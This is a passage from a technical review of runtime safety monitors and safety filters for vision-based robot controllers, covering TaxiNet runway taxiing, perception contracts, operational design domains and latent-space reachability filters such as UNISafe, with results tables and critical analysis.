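| KMWH | 98.8 → 99.5 | 96.5 → 98.3 | 95.3 → 90.5 | 96.9 → 94.8 |
| KATL | 99.4 → 99.9 | 99.2 → 99.8 | 97.5 → 94.3 | 98.8 → 97.9 |
| PAEI | 98.1 → 99.2 | 97.7 → 98.7 | 99.1 → 98.8 | 99.0 → 98.9 |
| KEWR (held out) | 95.3 → 98.1 | 96.7 → 98.8 | 94.9 → 89.0 | 95.0 → 91.1 |
| KSFO (held out) | 99.4 → 99.9 | 99.7 → 99.9 | 84.8 → 72.3 | 82.1 → 70.1 |

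On average, calibration raised recall from 98.0 to 99.2 percent and lowered accuracy from 94.3 to 89.8 percent. It cut the number of missed unsafe images by more than half but nearly doubled the total number of misclassified images.

Chakraborty and colleagues write that recall reached 99.5 percent or more on the training runways. Their table shows lower values in three of the six cases: 98.3 percent at KMWH under cloud, and 99.2 and 98.7 percent at PAEI. The calibration set contained no evening images, so these values don't contradict the theorem. Adding some from the test conditions brought average recall up to 99.5 percent.

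At KSFO in clear weather, calibration raised recall from 99.4 to 99.9 percent, so the monitor caught one more of every 200 unsafe images. But accuracy fell by 12.5 percentage points, so about one image in eight became a new false alarm. With recall so high, almost every remaining error is a false alarm, and false alarms make up more than 27 percent of all the KSFO images. If a quarter of the images were unsafe, as at KMWH, the monitor would flag about 37 percent of the safe ones. A designer could reasonably prefer the old threshold at KSFO.

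At PAEI, the same change of threshold reduced accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. The accuracy lost to a more cautious threshold therefore depends heavily on the runway, and the designer won't know it in advance for a runway that nobody has modelled.

Gupta and colleagues reported that their 2023 classifier, which had no calibration, averaged 93.5 percent recall and 95.8 percent accuracy on the same five runways. The 2024 classifier reached 98.0 percent recall before any calibration, so the other changes between the two versions raised recall more than calibration did. The later version used a longer horizon, a different way of computing the tube and ten more passes through the training data, and the results don't separate their effects.

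The table also gives no results for a competing monitor. The researchers trained another classifier on labels based on TaxiNet's prediction error but left out its results for brevity. The case against such labels therefore rests on comparing the labels themselves.

### What the monitor missed

The researchers found that some of the images the monitor correctly flagged were taken near the edge of the runway, and some showed markings that TaxiNet mistakes for the centreline. In one pair of similar images, the monitor flagged the daytime one and passed the night-time one. Both decisions were correct, because at night the lights along the centreline help TaxiNet find its position. But a few chosen images can't show which features the monitor relies on. A better test would be to switch off the lights in the simulator and render the night image again.

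The monitor's many mistakes near the boundary of the tube matter, even though the states there are only just safe or only just unsafe. For example, an aircraft that will leave the runway in 30 seconds is outside the ten-second tube for the first 20 seconds and then enters it. The first images that should raise the alarm therefore always come from the boundary, where the monitor is least reliable. It may still catch the failure, but probably later than the horizon suggests.

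Gupta and colleagues propose giving the monitor past images as well as the current one. This might help at the boundary, because a series of images shows whether the aircraft is drifting outwards or already recovering.

The misses on the runway with yellow lines, a marking absent from the training runways, are more worrying. That runway must be KEWR or KSFO, where recall after calibration was between 98.1 and 99.9 percent. A monitor can therefore have high average recall and still miss nearly every failure from one cause. If yellow lines caused 1 percent of the unsafe images, the monitor could miss all of them, giving no warning to an aircraft that met such a line, and still have 99 percent recall.

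Lowering the threshold wouldn't reliably fix this. It helps with borderline images, but the classifier can still misclassify an image with high confidence when the image contains a feature absent from training.

### A second sensor or a slower aircraft

Chakraborty and colleagues simulated the GPS fallback by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the true position and heading. The tube shrank considerably when these readings replaced TaxiNet's estimates.

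This test is rather generous, because independent errors of about a metre largely cancel out over the 25 readings in a second, whereas a real GPS receiver can be off in the same direction for minutes. The simulated sensor is also very good compared with the camera. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* reports that Boeing's TaxiNet network had an average error of 1.2 m in position and 7.9 degrees in heading on 11,108 images. An aircraft with a sensor as good as the simulated one could steer by it all the time and would hardly need the camera or the monitor.

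The gradual slowdown needs no other sensor, and TaxiNet keeps steering. The slowdown cut the unsafe share of the state space by 42 percent, to 14.83 percent, so more than half of the originally unsafe states remained unsafe.

The aircraft needs 50 metres to stop this way. At full speed it covers that distance in ten seconds, so an alarm at the very edge of the ten-second tube leaves just enough room. If the aircraft keeps to the same path while braking, its speed on reaching the edge of the runway follows from v² = 25 − 0.5 × (metres of path left):

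| Warning before failure | Path left | Speed at the runway edge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 50 m | 0 m/s |
| 8 s | 40 m | 2.2 m/s |
| 5 s | 25 m | 3.5 m/s |
| 2 s | 10 m | 4.5 m/s |

These figures assume the monitor raises an alarm on every image. If it misses one image in ten, the stopping distance grows to about 56 m, and even the earliest warning comes too late. The equations behind the 42 percent reduction leave more margin for error, because in them the aircraft turns more tightly as it slows.

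Braking harder would shorten the distance. At 1 m/s², the aircraft would stop in 12.5 m, so two and a half seconds of warning would be enough. With gentle braking, an isolated false alarm barely slows the aircraft, but frequent ones can still stop it. A monitor that flags 37 percent of safe images, as the one at KSFO might, would take about 0.09 m/s off the aircraft's speed every second and stop it within a minute. This assumes that the aircraft doesn't speed up again after a safe image, which is unclear from the description of the fallback.

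A monitor can instead wait for several alarms in a row before taking a drastic action such as aborting. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* models a check that 82.1 percent of images pass. If each image had an independent 17.9 percent chance of failing, three failures in a row would happen only about 0.6 percent of the time. But consecutive frames look alike, so when one fails the check, the next is likely to fail too. Real aborts would then be more frequent than the model predicts.

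### Making sure the warning comes in time

No threshold can help if the aircraft is already somewhere the fallback doesn't work. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) criticises earlier work for assuming that a safe fallback is always available. For example, a drone that lands as soon as its camera becomes unreliable may come down in a tree or on a road.

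The controller makes two plans at every step. The first continues the task using the camera. The second uses only measurements that remain reliable without the camera, and it must bring the robot within a fixed time to a state where it can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing on open ground in the case of a drone. The robot takes a step only if the second plan remains possible.

This is particularly useful when vision fails suddenly. In one simulation, aircraft taxied well in clear weather until rain began after 20 seconds. The network's estimates deteriorated at once, and all 20 aircraft ran off the runway. A monitor can't warn of a failure ten seconds ahead if the rain that causes it hasn't started. It can only react quickly, so the aircraft needs to keep enough room to stop.

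Sinha and colleagues also calibrate their monitor for whole runs, because a robot checks many similar images in succession. This matters because, as Luo and colleagues explain, the usual guarantee covers each unsafe situation on its own, and the misses may be correlated. They argue that this matters little to one driver, who will rarely be in danger more than once, but that a company with a large fleet could see several warnings fail together.

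The TaxiNet monitor could be calibrated for runs in a similar way. A designer would simulate 199 failing runs that begin with room to stop, and record the highest σ in each run while there is still room. Setting the threshold at the tenth lowest of these values would give at least 95 percent of similar failing runs an alarm while there is still room to stop. A single alarm from the gradual fallback reduces speed by only 0.01 m/s, so this calibration would suit a fallback that keeps braking once triggered. The designer would also need to count false alarms per run, because a long safe run gives the monitor many chances to raise one.

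### Retraining TaxiNet on its own failures

The unsafe images can also improve the controller itself. Chakraborty and colleagues took images from the unsafe regions at KMWH, in the morning and at night in clear weather, and labelled each with the aircraft's true position and heading. They then trained TaxiNet further on these images and its original training data. They had to repeat the failure images so that there were enough to affect the training, and keep the original images so that the network wouldn't forget what it had learned.

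The tube shrank by 20 percent. The network's prediction error also fell by 10 percent over 125 random runs at KATL, even though none of the new images came from there. This suggests that the network learned something more general than the markings at KMWH.

But the retrained controller also failed from some states at KATL that had been safe before. It still left that runway in places where another runway merges from the right, a feature the added images didn't contain. So a smaller tube may not lie entirely inside the old one, and an operator who relied on particular starting positions would have to check them again.

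Retraining also requires more access than adding a monitor does. To retrain, the designer needs a network that can still be trained, the original training data or similar data, and the true position for every new image. A monitor can be added even when nobody can change the network, as long as the designer can run the controller in the simulator.

The researchers completed only one round but suggest repeating the process, using each retrained network to find new failures. Each round would change the tube, so the monitor would need newly labelled images, further training and a new threshold before it could monitor the improved controller.

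## Describing the environments in which the controller is safe

A monitor trained on labelled failures can be confidently wrong about a feature missing from its training images, such as the yellow lines. Designers can instead describe the conditions in which the controller works and treat all others as unsafe, so they don't have to find every kind of failure in advance. But the controller must be safe in all the listed conditions, and the robot must be able to detect whether those conditions hold.

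### Perception contracts

A perception contract is a bound on what the vision module may report in each state. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a function M that gives a set of permitted estimates, M(x), for every state x. It has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state and every listed environment, the vision module's estimate lies in M(x).
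- Correctness: the robot stays safe even if the controller receives the worst estimates that M permits, at every step.

Together, these conditions imply that the whole system is safe. The robot begins in a state that the correctness analysis covers. Its estimate in that state lies in M(x), so the analysis also covers the next state, and the same argument applies at every later step. Conformance has to hold in every state the robot will reach. Those states aren't known beforehand, but an overestimate of them is enough, such as the whole width of the runway.

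The two conditions pull in opposite directions, as TaxiNet shows. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. In its steering law, one degree of heading error has the same effect as 0.44/0.74, or about 0.6 m, of position error. For small angles, the worst pattern of errors takes the aircraft only about 1 percent farther from the centreline than a constant error of the same size. On a runway with 10 m on each side, a contract with the same limits everywhere is therefore correct for this start if

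position error (m) + 0.6 × heading error (degrees) < about 9.9

A contract that permits errors of 3 m and 5 degrees gives a total of 6 and passes, while one that permits 8 m and 10 degrees gives 14 and fails. If the network makes errors that large in some environments, widening the contract to permit them breaks the proof, so the designer has to remove those environments from the list instead.

### Learning a contract and shrinking the list

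Li and colleagues' algorithm, DaRePC, searches for a contract and a set of environments together. It begins with all the environments under consideration, a nominal environment in which the robot works from at least one start, and a set of starting states. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Sample n states and environments, run the vision module on each, and fit an ordinary regression to the estimates. The result, M_c(x), is the typical estimate in state x.
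2. Measure how far each estimate lies from M_c(x), and fit a radius M_r(x) that covers a chosen share q of these distances. The contract M(x) is the ball of radius M_r(x) around M_c(x).
3. Compute all the states the robot could reach from the starting states if every estimate could be anything in M(x).
4. If the reachable states always meet the safety requirement, accept these starting states. If at some moment all of them violate it, stop and report a counterexample.
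5. If only some of them violate it, split the starting states into two groups, remove environments in which the estimates are far from the truth, and repeat the process with what remains.

Step 3 works forwards from the start of a run, whereas the backward reachable tube works back from failure. Step 2 uses quantile regression, which chooses the radius that minimises

Σ q (rᵢ − M_r(xᵢ)) over estimates outside the ball + Σ (1 − q)(M_r(xᵢ) − rᵢ) over estimates inside it

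where rᵢ is the distance of estimate i from the centre. With q = 0.91, a metre outside the ball costs about ten times as much as a metre of unused radius. The radius therefore grows until about 91 percent of the estimates are inside.

The number of samples comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over a sample can be from the true average. Let p be the true share of estimates that conform and p̂ the share in the sample. The chance that p̂ exceeds p by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to an acceptable risk δ gives

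n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this is 6.908/0.0002, or about 34,500 samples. Halving ε would quadruple the number, while making δ ten times smaller would add only about 11,500.

The formula doesn't include the number of state variables, a large advantage over a grid. But like the bound on learned tubes, it limits only an average, so the bad estimates could all come from one stretch of the approach. The inequality also assumes the contract was chosen before the samples were drawn, whereas DaRePC fits the contract to the same samples it then counts, so a check on fresh data is more trustworthy.

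### Landing an aircraft and racing a drone

Li and colleagues tested DaRePC on two simulated systems. In the first, an aircraft descends to a runway from about 2.3 km away. A neural network finds known points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation converts them into the aircraft's position and heading. The aircraft must stay within a series of shrinking boxes around its planned path. If it leaves them, it has to abandon the landing, so an unsafe run does not necessarily end in a crash. In the second system, a drone flies through a sequence of gates in a photorealistic model of the team's laboratory.

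| | Auto-landing | Drone racing |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 12 |
| Environment parameters | ambient light, sun angle | ambient light, fog |
| Refinements of the environment set | 12 | 23 |
| Target conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Conformance on the fitted samples | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance during new runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe runs inside the accepted environments | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
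| Unsafe runs outside them | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

For landing, the accepted region had an irregular shape. DaRePC rejected many very dim or very bright conditions. It also rejected nearly normal ambient light when the sun was 14 to 23 degrees from the runway direction, because glare hid the points the network needed. At the same sun angles, the network worked well in weaker ambient light because the sun made up for the missing light. A designer who varied brightness and sun angle separately could easily have missed this interaction.

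DaRePC also found real failures. When the aircraft could start anywhere between 100 and 140 m above the ground, instead of between 118 and 122 m, the algorithm returned a group of starting states and environments as a counterexample. All 30 simulated runs from that group violated the requirement.

The results support the accepted regions but don't prove that the controller is safe in them. The safety proof requires every estimate to conform, and 410 of the 30,000 estimates in the 30 landing runs did not. That is about 14 per run, so unless a few runs contained nearly all of them, the proof doesn't apply to a typical landing. One run left the computed reachable states, though it still met the requirement. A single bad estimate probably moves the aircraft very little, but a long series of them in glare could move it a lot. With 95 percent confidence, the 30 safe landing runs rule out only failure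 rates above about 10 percent, and the drone's 20 runs rule out only rates above about 14 percent.

DaRePC may also reject environments needlessly, because it removes them based on vision error, and a large vision error doesn't always lead to a closed-loop failure. Two of the ten landings outside the accepted region were safe. DaRePC may still have been right to reject those two environments, since an environment qualifies only if it is safe from every starting state, and each run tests only one starting state.

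### Working back from the estimate to the state

A robot can't check a perception contract directly while it is moving, because M(x) depends on the true state x, which the robot doesn't know. Li and colleagues suggest using the contract in reverse. The preimage of an estimate y contains all the states in which the contract permits that estimate:

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}

If the vision module conforms to the contract, the true state is always in this set. A monitor can therefore raise the alarm whenever the set contains a dangerous state.

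Suppose TaxiNet's position estimate is within 1 m of the truth when the aircraft is up to 6 m from the centreline, and within 5 m when it is farther out. If the network estimates 5 m to the right, the aircraft could be 4 to 10 m to the right, a range that includes the edge of the runway. If it estimates 2 m to the right, the aircraft could be 1 to 3 m or 6 to 7 m to the right. An ordinary error margin around the estimate would not include the second range. This set of possible positions, the preimage, depends only on the estimate, so two images with the same estimate lead to the same decision even if one of them has heavy glare.

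*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses preimages to correct the controller's input instead of raising an alarm. The system finds the states consistent with the current estimate, picks the riskiest one that is still recoverable, and gives the controller the reading that perfect vision would produce there. For example, if the car ahead could be 15 to 25 m away, the controller acts as though it were 15 m away.

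The tests used a simulated cruise control, which had to keep a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car in front. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. All 54 were safe with perfect vision, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with the learned vision modules. In the other 45, the car collided or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 (73 percent) safe. These 33 drives took on average 2.8 percent longer than the same drives with perfect vision, so the added safety did not come from driving much more slowly.

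Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to preimages that did not contain the true state. On test data, the preimage contained it 91.2 percent of the time. The explanation is plausible but incomplete. One steering method had nine of the failures and another had three, while the third had none in 15 scenarios with the same roads and weather. Some controllers apparently tolerate a wrong preimage better than others. It would help to know how often the preimage was also wrong in the 33 successful drives.

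Choosing the riskiest state also suits braking better than steering. Braking for a car 15 m ahead is still safe if that car is actually 25 m ahead. But if the preimage includes positions near both edges of the lane, steering away from one edge brings the vehicle closer to the other. The safety theorem assumes that a command safe in a riskier state is also safe in every less risky one, and ranking states by distance from the lane centre alone doesn't satisfy this assumption.

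Miao and colleagues trained a network to generate plausible states for each estimate, instead of computing the preimage from a contract. The training data were 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states from three hours of simulated driving. A true preimage includes every state that could produce the estimate, however rare. The network is likely to generate mostly states that were common in its training data, so it could leave out the unusual and dangerous ones.

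In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) had already tested a similar method on a real quadcopter. Their network takes the estimated position of a landing pad and outputs an ellipsoid that should contain the true position. The quadcopter lands only if the ellipsoid fits inside a box 10 cm wide and 5 cm high. Otherwise it moves closer and measures again. It landed safely in all ten trials, while a version that always used the first estimate landed safely in one of ten.

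The main source of error was a delay between the camera and the system that tracked the quadcopter. When the researchers lengthened this delay by changing a buffer setting, the share of true positions outside the ellipsoid rose from 0.19 to 11.05 percent. Such a setting is easy to overlook when listing environment parameters, because it does not describe the scene in front of the camera.

### Requirements derived without the vision module

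A contract learned from samples gives little information about environments that nobody sampled. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by leaving the camera and the vision network out of the analysis. They work out which sequences of estimates would keep the aircraft safe, whatever produced them. The result is the weakest assumption, which a vision module satisfies if and only if it keeps the aircraft safe.

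For TaxiNet, the taxiway is divided into three strips and the heading into three ranges, which gives nine possible estimates. The controller can turn left, turn right or go straight. Failure means being more than 8 m from the centreline or more than 35 degrees off course. The algorithm lets the estimates take any value and marks every sequence that leads to failure. It then works backwards to mark the situations in which no later estimate could prevent failure, and the assumption is whatever remains unmarked.

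The estimate often does not have to be accurate for the controller to be safe. If the aircraft is in the right-hand strip and pointing right, it has to turn left, so any of the three estimates (of nine) that produce a left turn is acceptable. If it is in the same strip but pointing straight ahead, six of the nine are acceptable.

To use the assumption as a monitor, Păsăreanu and colleagues built a version that needs only the estimates, not the true state. In general, such a monitor has to be stricter because it works from less information. For TaxiNet, it has seven internal states, which match the seven combinations of strip and heading that the model aircraft can reach without failing. With 101 strips, it has 301 states, and the computation took about 82 seconds.

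This match explains how the monitor works without the true state. In the model, the starting position and the commands determine where the aircraft is, so the monitor in effect tracks its position from past steering. Wind or uneven tarmac would gradually move a real aircraft away from the calculated position. The guarantee covers every kind of weather and paint, but only if the model of the aircraft's motion is right.

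The monitor also aborts often. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured how often the real network gives each estimate. If position and heading errors are independent, then according to their figures an aircraft in the right-hand strip and pointing right receives an estimate that makes it turn left only about 74 percent of the time. The monitor aborts the other 26 percent or so. As a run gets longer, the chance of an abort approaches 100 percent, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

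An abort may come too late, because the aircraft needs 12.5 m to stop even if it brakes at 1 m/s². If it points 12 to 35 degrees outwards and keeps that heading while braking, it drifts 2.5 to 7.2 m sideways, but an aircraft in the right-hand strip has at most 5.3 m of room. The analysis assumes that the danger ends with an abort, so a designer would have to add the stopping distance to the model.

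### Operational design domains that a robot can check

Another option is to describe the safe conditions in terms of the surroundings, such as daylight, rain or the state of the runway. Engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a system may operate. Sprockhoff, Durak and their co-authors, writing about unmanned aircraft and urban air transport, hold that a learned function can be safe only if it runs solely in the environmental conditions specified for it. A robot can follow that rule only if it can measure those conditions.

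Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, learn such a domain for TaxiNet from simulated runs. They first discard everything the aircraft couldn't reliably observe in operation, such as its true position, which is always available in the simulator. They also suggest leaving out the camera image and the network's own estimates, since the monitor is supposed to check those. They then cut the runs into short segments, label each one by what happens a few steps later, and train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the label. They weight the training so that the tree errs toward false alarms rather than missed dangers.

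The first monitor used only the time of day, the weather and the starting position. After 500 simulated runs, it raised the alarm mainly on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow caused the network to make errors. But in many runs the aircraft still left the runway near the markers at 1,000 feet, where a long patch of skid marks covered the centreline. None of the monitor's inputs could distinguish this patch from clean tarmac.

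Torfah and colleagues then added skid marks to the inputs. After ten time steps on a marked stretch, the new monitor switched from TaxiNet to a stand-in for manual control, which brought the aircraft back to the centre. It switched back to TaxiNet once the marks ended. They report example runs but no recall or false alarm rates, so it is hard to say how well either monitor works overall. Skid marks are also easier to observe in a simulator than on a real runway. A real aircraft would need an up-to-date survey of the runway or another vision system, and that system might fail in the same places.

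A monitor that can't observe the true state has to estimate the risk from what it can observe. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) define the ideal monitor as the one whose risk estimates have the smallest average squared error, given the observations so far. Even this monitor is sometimes wrong, because safe and dangerous situations can look the same. They call a monitor cautious if its risk estimate is never below the ideal monitor's.

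A cautious monitor uses a learned model of how the system moves between states, with a range for each probability instead of one value. Suppose a plane is approaching a runway where a truck is waiting, and the learned range for the chance that the truck drives onto the runway is 5 to 20 percent. The monitor uses whichever value in that range gives the highest risk, here 20 percent. More data narrow the range, which makes the monitor less cautious. In the paper's tests, these monitors did better than classifiers trained directly on the same amount of data. However, the monitors are cautious only if the true probabilities lie within the learned ranges and the list of states is right.

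### The cost of refusing everything else

Treating unlisted conditions as unsafe can rule out most of the environments where a robot could work. Torfah and colleagues give an example that divides TaxiNet's conditions into 16 times of day, 6 cloud types, 4 levels of rain and 8 starting positions. That makes 3,072 combinations, before counting skid marks. Their 500 runs can have covered at most about one in six of these, and a monitor that accepted only tested combinations would reject the rest. The decision tree avoids this by treating untested combinations like similar tested ones, which is reasonable for an hour's difference in the time of day but less so for a new cloud type.

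DaRePC's rejections may also be disruptive. In a separate test on the landing system, three refinements removed 11 percent of the sampled data and six removed 22 percent. If later refinements removed data at the same rate, the 12 needed for the accepted region would remove almost 40 percent. An aircraft that abandons a landing because of glare would face nearly the same glare on its next attempt, so it might have to divert to another airport.

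Refusing to use the controller outside the conditions listed as safe improves safety only if the fallback is safer there. For example, if a vision-based controller fails once in 1,000 runs in weather not listed as safe, and a tired human supervisor fails once in 500, handing over control doubles the failure rate. People also tend to disregard an overcautious monitor, so Torfah and colleagues prefer a monitor that misses a few dangers to one that misses none but raises many false alarms.

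A designer can also test the conditions in which safety is unproven, instead of forbidding them all. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a braking system that takes the median of distance readings from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are within the permitted error, so the median is too, however wrong the camera is. These conditions need no testing, so the designer can use the whole test budget on the others.

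Suppose the guarantees cover 80 percent of driving conditions. By the rule of three, 300 tests without a failure in the other 20 percent put an upper bound of about 1 percent on the failure rate there, and about 0.2 percent on the overall rate. If the same 300 tests were spread over all conditions, the bound on the overall rate would be about 1 percent. Vin and colleagues likewise obtained stronger results for a braking system and a drone than whole-system testing did with the same computing budget. The car can keep driving in the rain, but with a weaker guarantee than in dry weather.

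A list of safe conditions gives no protection against features it doesn't mention. Even if the designer treats every unlisted condition as unsafe, the monitor can apply that rule only to the features it measures. Li and colleagues, for example, accept certain combinations of ambient light and sun angle for landing. A monitor that checks only those two features would let the aircraft land on a runway with unfamiliar paint whenever the light and sun angle were acceptable.

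Adding location to the list helps because an aircraft can easily check which airport it is at. But the monitor would then reject every untested airport, including many where the controller would work well. It would also still accept a tested airport after someone repainted the runway, unless the list had an expiry date or the airport reported the change.

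## Learning the unsafe set from robot data with a world model

Computing a tube requires a simulator, and listing safe conditions requires features that somebody can name and measure. Neither may be available for a robot arm that picks up an open bag of sweets. No formula predicts well how the bag folds and the sweets slide, and nobody can write "about to spill" as a range of positions and speeds. But a spill is easy to recognise in a photograph once it has happened. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) build a monitor by recording a robot handling the bag, labelling the images that show spilled sweets, and using a learned model to work out which earlier situations lead to a spill.

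### From labelled images to a safety value

Their latent safety filter combines a world model, trained on recorded observations and actions, with a safety calculation. It has four parts:

1. An encoder compresses the current camera images, and readings such as the arm's joint angles, into a latent state z.
2. The latent dynamics predict the next latent state z′ from z and an action a.
3. A failure classifier ℓ(z) outputs a positive number if the observation looks safe and a negative one if it shows a failure.
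4. A value function V(z) estimates how close the robot will come to failure if it acts as safely as it can from now on.

People only have to label failures that are already visible. If ℓ is the classifier's output, the training loss is max(0, δ − ℓ) for each safe image and max(0, δ + ℓ) for each failure. The loss reaches zero only when ℓ is at least δ on safe images and at most −δ on failures. Because δ is positive, a classifier that outputs zero for every image still has a positive loss.

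The value function then extends the labels backwards in time:

V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over a of E[V(z′)] }

Here E is the average over the next latent states the model predicts. This is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability again, with the classifier in place of the distance to the runway edge and the latent dynamics in place of the equations of motion. In one experiment, the latent state had 544 numbers, far too many for a grid, so the researchers approximate V by reinforcement learning on runs simulated by the world model. They discount the future slightly to help the calculation converge.

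The maximum over actions changes what counts as unsafe. For TaxiNet, a state was unsafe if the aircraft would leave the runway under its existing controller. Here, a negative V means that, according to the model, no action can prevent the failure. Retraining the task controller therefore doesn't make V out of date, and one filter can protect several controllers. But when the current controller is heading for failure, the filter intervenes only when the last chance to prevent it is about to disappear.

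At each step, the filter predicts the next latent state z′ for the action the controller proposes. If V(z′) is above a threshold ε, the robot executes that action. Otherwise it executes the fallback action, the one with the highest value. If V were exact, ε could be zero, but the researchers used 0.3 on the real arm to allow for errors and delays.

### Tests with a car, blocks and sweets

The first test used a simulated car that moves at a constant 1 m/s and must steer around a circular obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly on a grid. The researchers trained the world model on 2,000 runs of random steering, recorded as small colour images with the car's heading. For comparison, they trained a second value function using the true state, the equations of motion and the obstacle's position.

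In the paper's table, the image-based filter had a recall of about 98.6 percent and a false alarm rate of 2.7 percent, compared with 95.0 and 1.0 percent for the filter that used the true state. They were about equally accurate, with F1 scores of 0.984 and 0.987. The image-based fallback kept the car safe from 240 of 250 difficult but survivable starts, and the true-state fallback did so from 246. Working from images therefore reduced performance very little, although random runs cover a small arena much better than they would cover a kitchen.

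The second test was also simulated, but failure was harder to define. An arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks, as long as neither fell over. In one example run, V turned negative at step 14, as the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 runs, the filter cut failures from 18 (36 percent) to 10 (20 percent), and all the other runs succeeded. Chance could explain some of the gain. Another filter, which estimates the probability of failure, was sensitive to its threshold. With a loose threshold, 28 percent of runs failed. With a strict one, 22 percent failed and another 70 percent never finished.

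For the real bag of Skittles, the researchers recorded 1,300 runs: 1,000 random movements, 150 clean lifts and 150 lifts that spilled. They trained a deliberately bad controller by demonstrating lifts from the closed end of a bag whose opening was secretly sealed. With an open bag, this controller spilled in about 11 of 15 runs, often losing most of the contents. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15, and in three of those only one sweet fell out. A good controller spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't hinder it.

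The filter also worked with green and purple Skittles bags and on a black tablecloth, none of which were in its training data. It failed with two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised them as similar bags, but the latent dynamics predicted the motion of the softer Skittles bags. Each of these tests replayed one recorded unsafe lift, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

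Another limitation is that the world model can only predict failures if its training data includes them. Collecting 150 examples is much more expensive when the failure is driving an aircraft off a runway than when it is spilling sweets. A new kind of failure also normally requires new training, although *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify one with an image while the robot is in use. The approach has spread to other robots. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes obstacle avoidance on a real Unitree G1 humanoid.

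### Escapes that could never happen

The main objection is that a world model can predict a safe future in a situation missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car has to avoid two regions, one of which it never enters in the training data. In the world model's prediction of the car driving into that region, the car vanished and reappeared somewhere safe. A value function trained on such predictions learns to rate driving into the region as safe.

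Their filter, UNISafe, adds uncertain predictions to the failure set. To measure uncertainty, the researchers train an ensemble of five or ten small networks to predict the next latent state, each as a bell curve with a centre and a spread. The uncertainty of a transition is

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. Suppose a block may slide a little or a lot, depending on friction. If all the networks predict the same wide spread, their average is equally wide and u is zero. The outcome is random, but the networks agree on how random. If each network predicts a narrow spread in a different place, the average is much wider than any single prediction and u is large. This usually means that the training data contained little about this kind of movement.

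The new failure margin is

ℓ̃ = min { ℓ(z), κ(ε_u − u) }

where ε_u is the highest acceptable uncertainty and κ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if the observation shows a failure or if the transition is too uncertain. The rest of the calculation is unchanged, so V also becomes negative in states from which the robot can't avoid ending up somewhere uncertain.

The score has to measure the transition, because the predicted state can look ordinary. The car that reappeared in a safe place was in a familiar position, but no familiar action could have taken it there. In a test with no failures in the training data, a filter that measured only how unusual each latent state was caught 56 percent of the unsafe states. UNISafe caught 95 percent and wrongly rejected 7 percent of the safe ones.

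This test suited UNISafe well, though, because the training data consisted of 1,000 safe runs, so the unseen and unsafe regions were nearly the same. In another version of the car problem, the area outside the arena was unfamiliar but harmless. The uncertainty penalty would have made the filter too cautious there, so the researchers switched it off during training using the car's true position, which a designer with only camera recordings wouldn't have.

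### Choosing the limit on uncertainty

Seo and colleagues calibrate the limit on familiar situations because no one has a representative sample of unseen ones. For each held-out run similar to the training data, they find the uncertainty that only 5 percent of its transitions exceed. In their main simulation, they used 100 such runs and set the limit, ε_u, to the 96th smallest of these values. If a new run is exchangeable with these runs, there is at least a 95 percent chance that no more than 5 percent of its transitions will exceed the limit.

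The calibration here bounds false alarms on familiar runs but doesn't bound how many unfamiliar dangers go undetected. The TaxiNet monitor has the reverse guarantee, because Chakraborty and colleagues calibrated it on unsafe images and bounded the share it would miss. The exact limit can matter a great deal. On the car problem with no recorded failures, raising the limit by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states caught from 95 to 43 percent, while lowering it by 0.3 increased the share of safe states rejected from 7 to 15 percent.

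The larger simulation had an arm pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The world model learned from 3,000 runs, both safe and unsafe. Each row below shows results from 1,000 new starting positions:

| Filter | Success (%) | Failure (%) | Unfinished (%) | Actions overridden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Latent safety filter | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
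| UNISafe | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |
| UNISafe with a simpler uncertainty measure | 54 | 18 | 28 | 51 |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the original filter but overrode the controller about five times as often. The simpler measure in the last row, which also counts ordinary randomness as uncertainty, prevented slightly more failures, but more than a quarter of its runs never finished.

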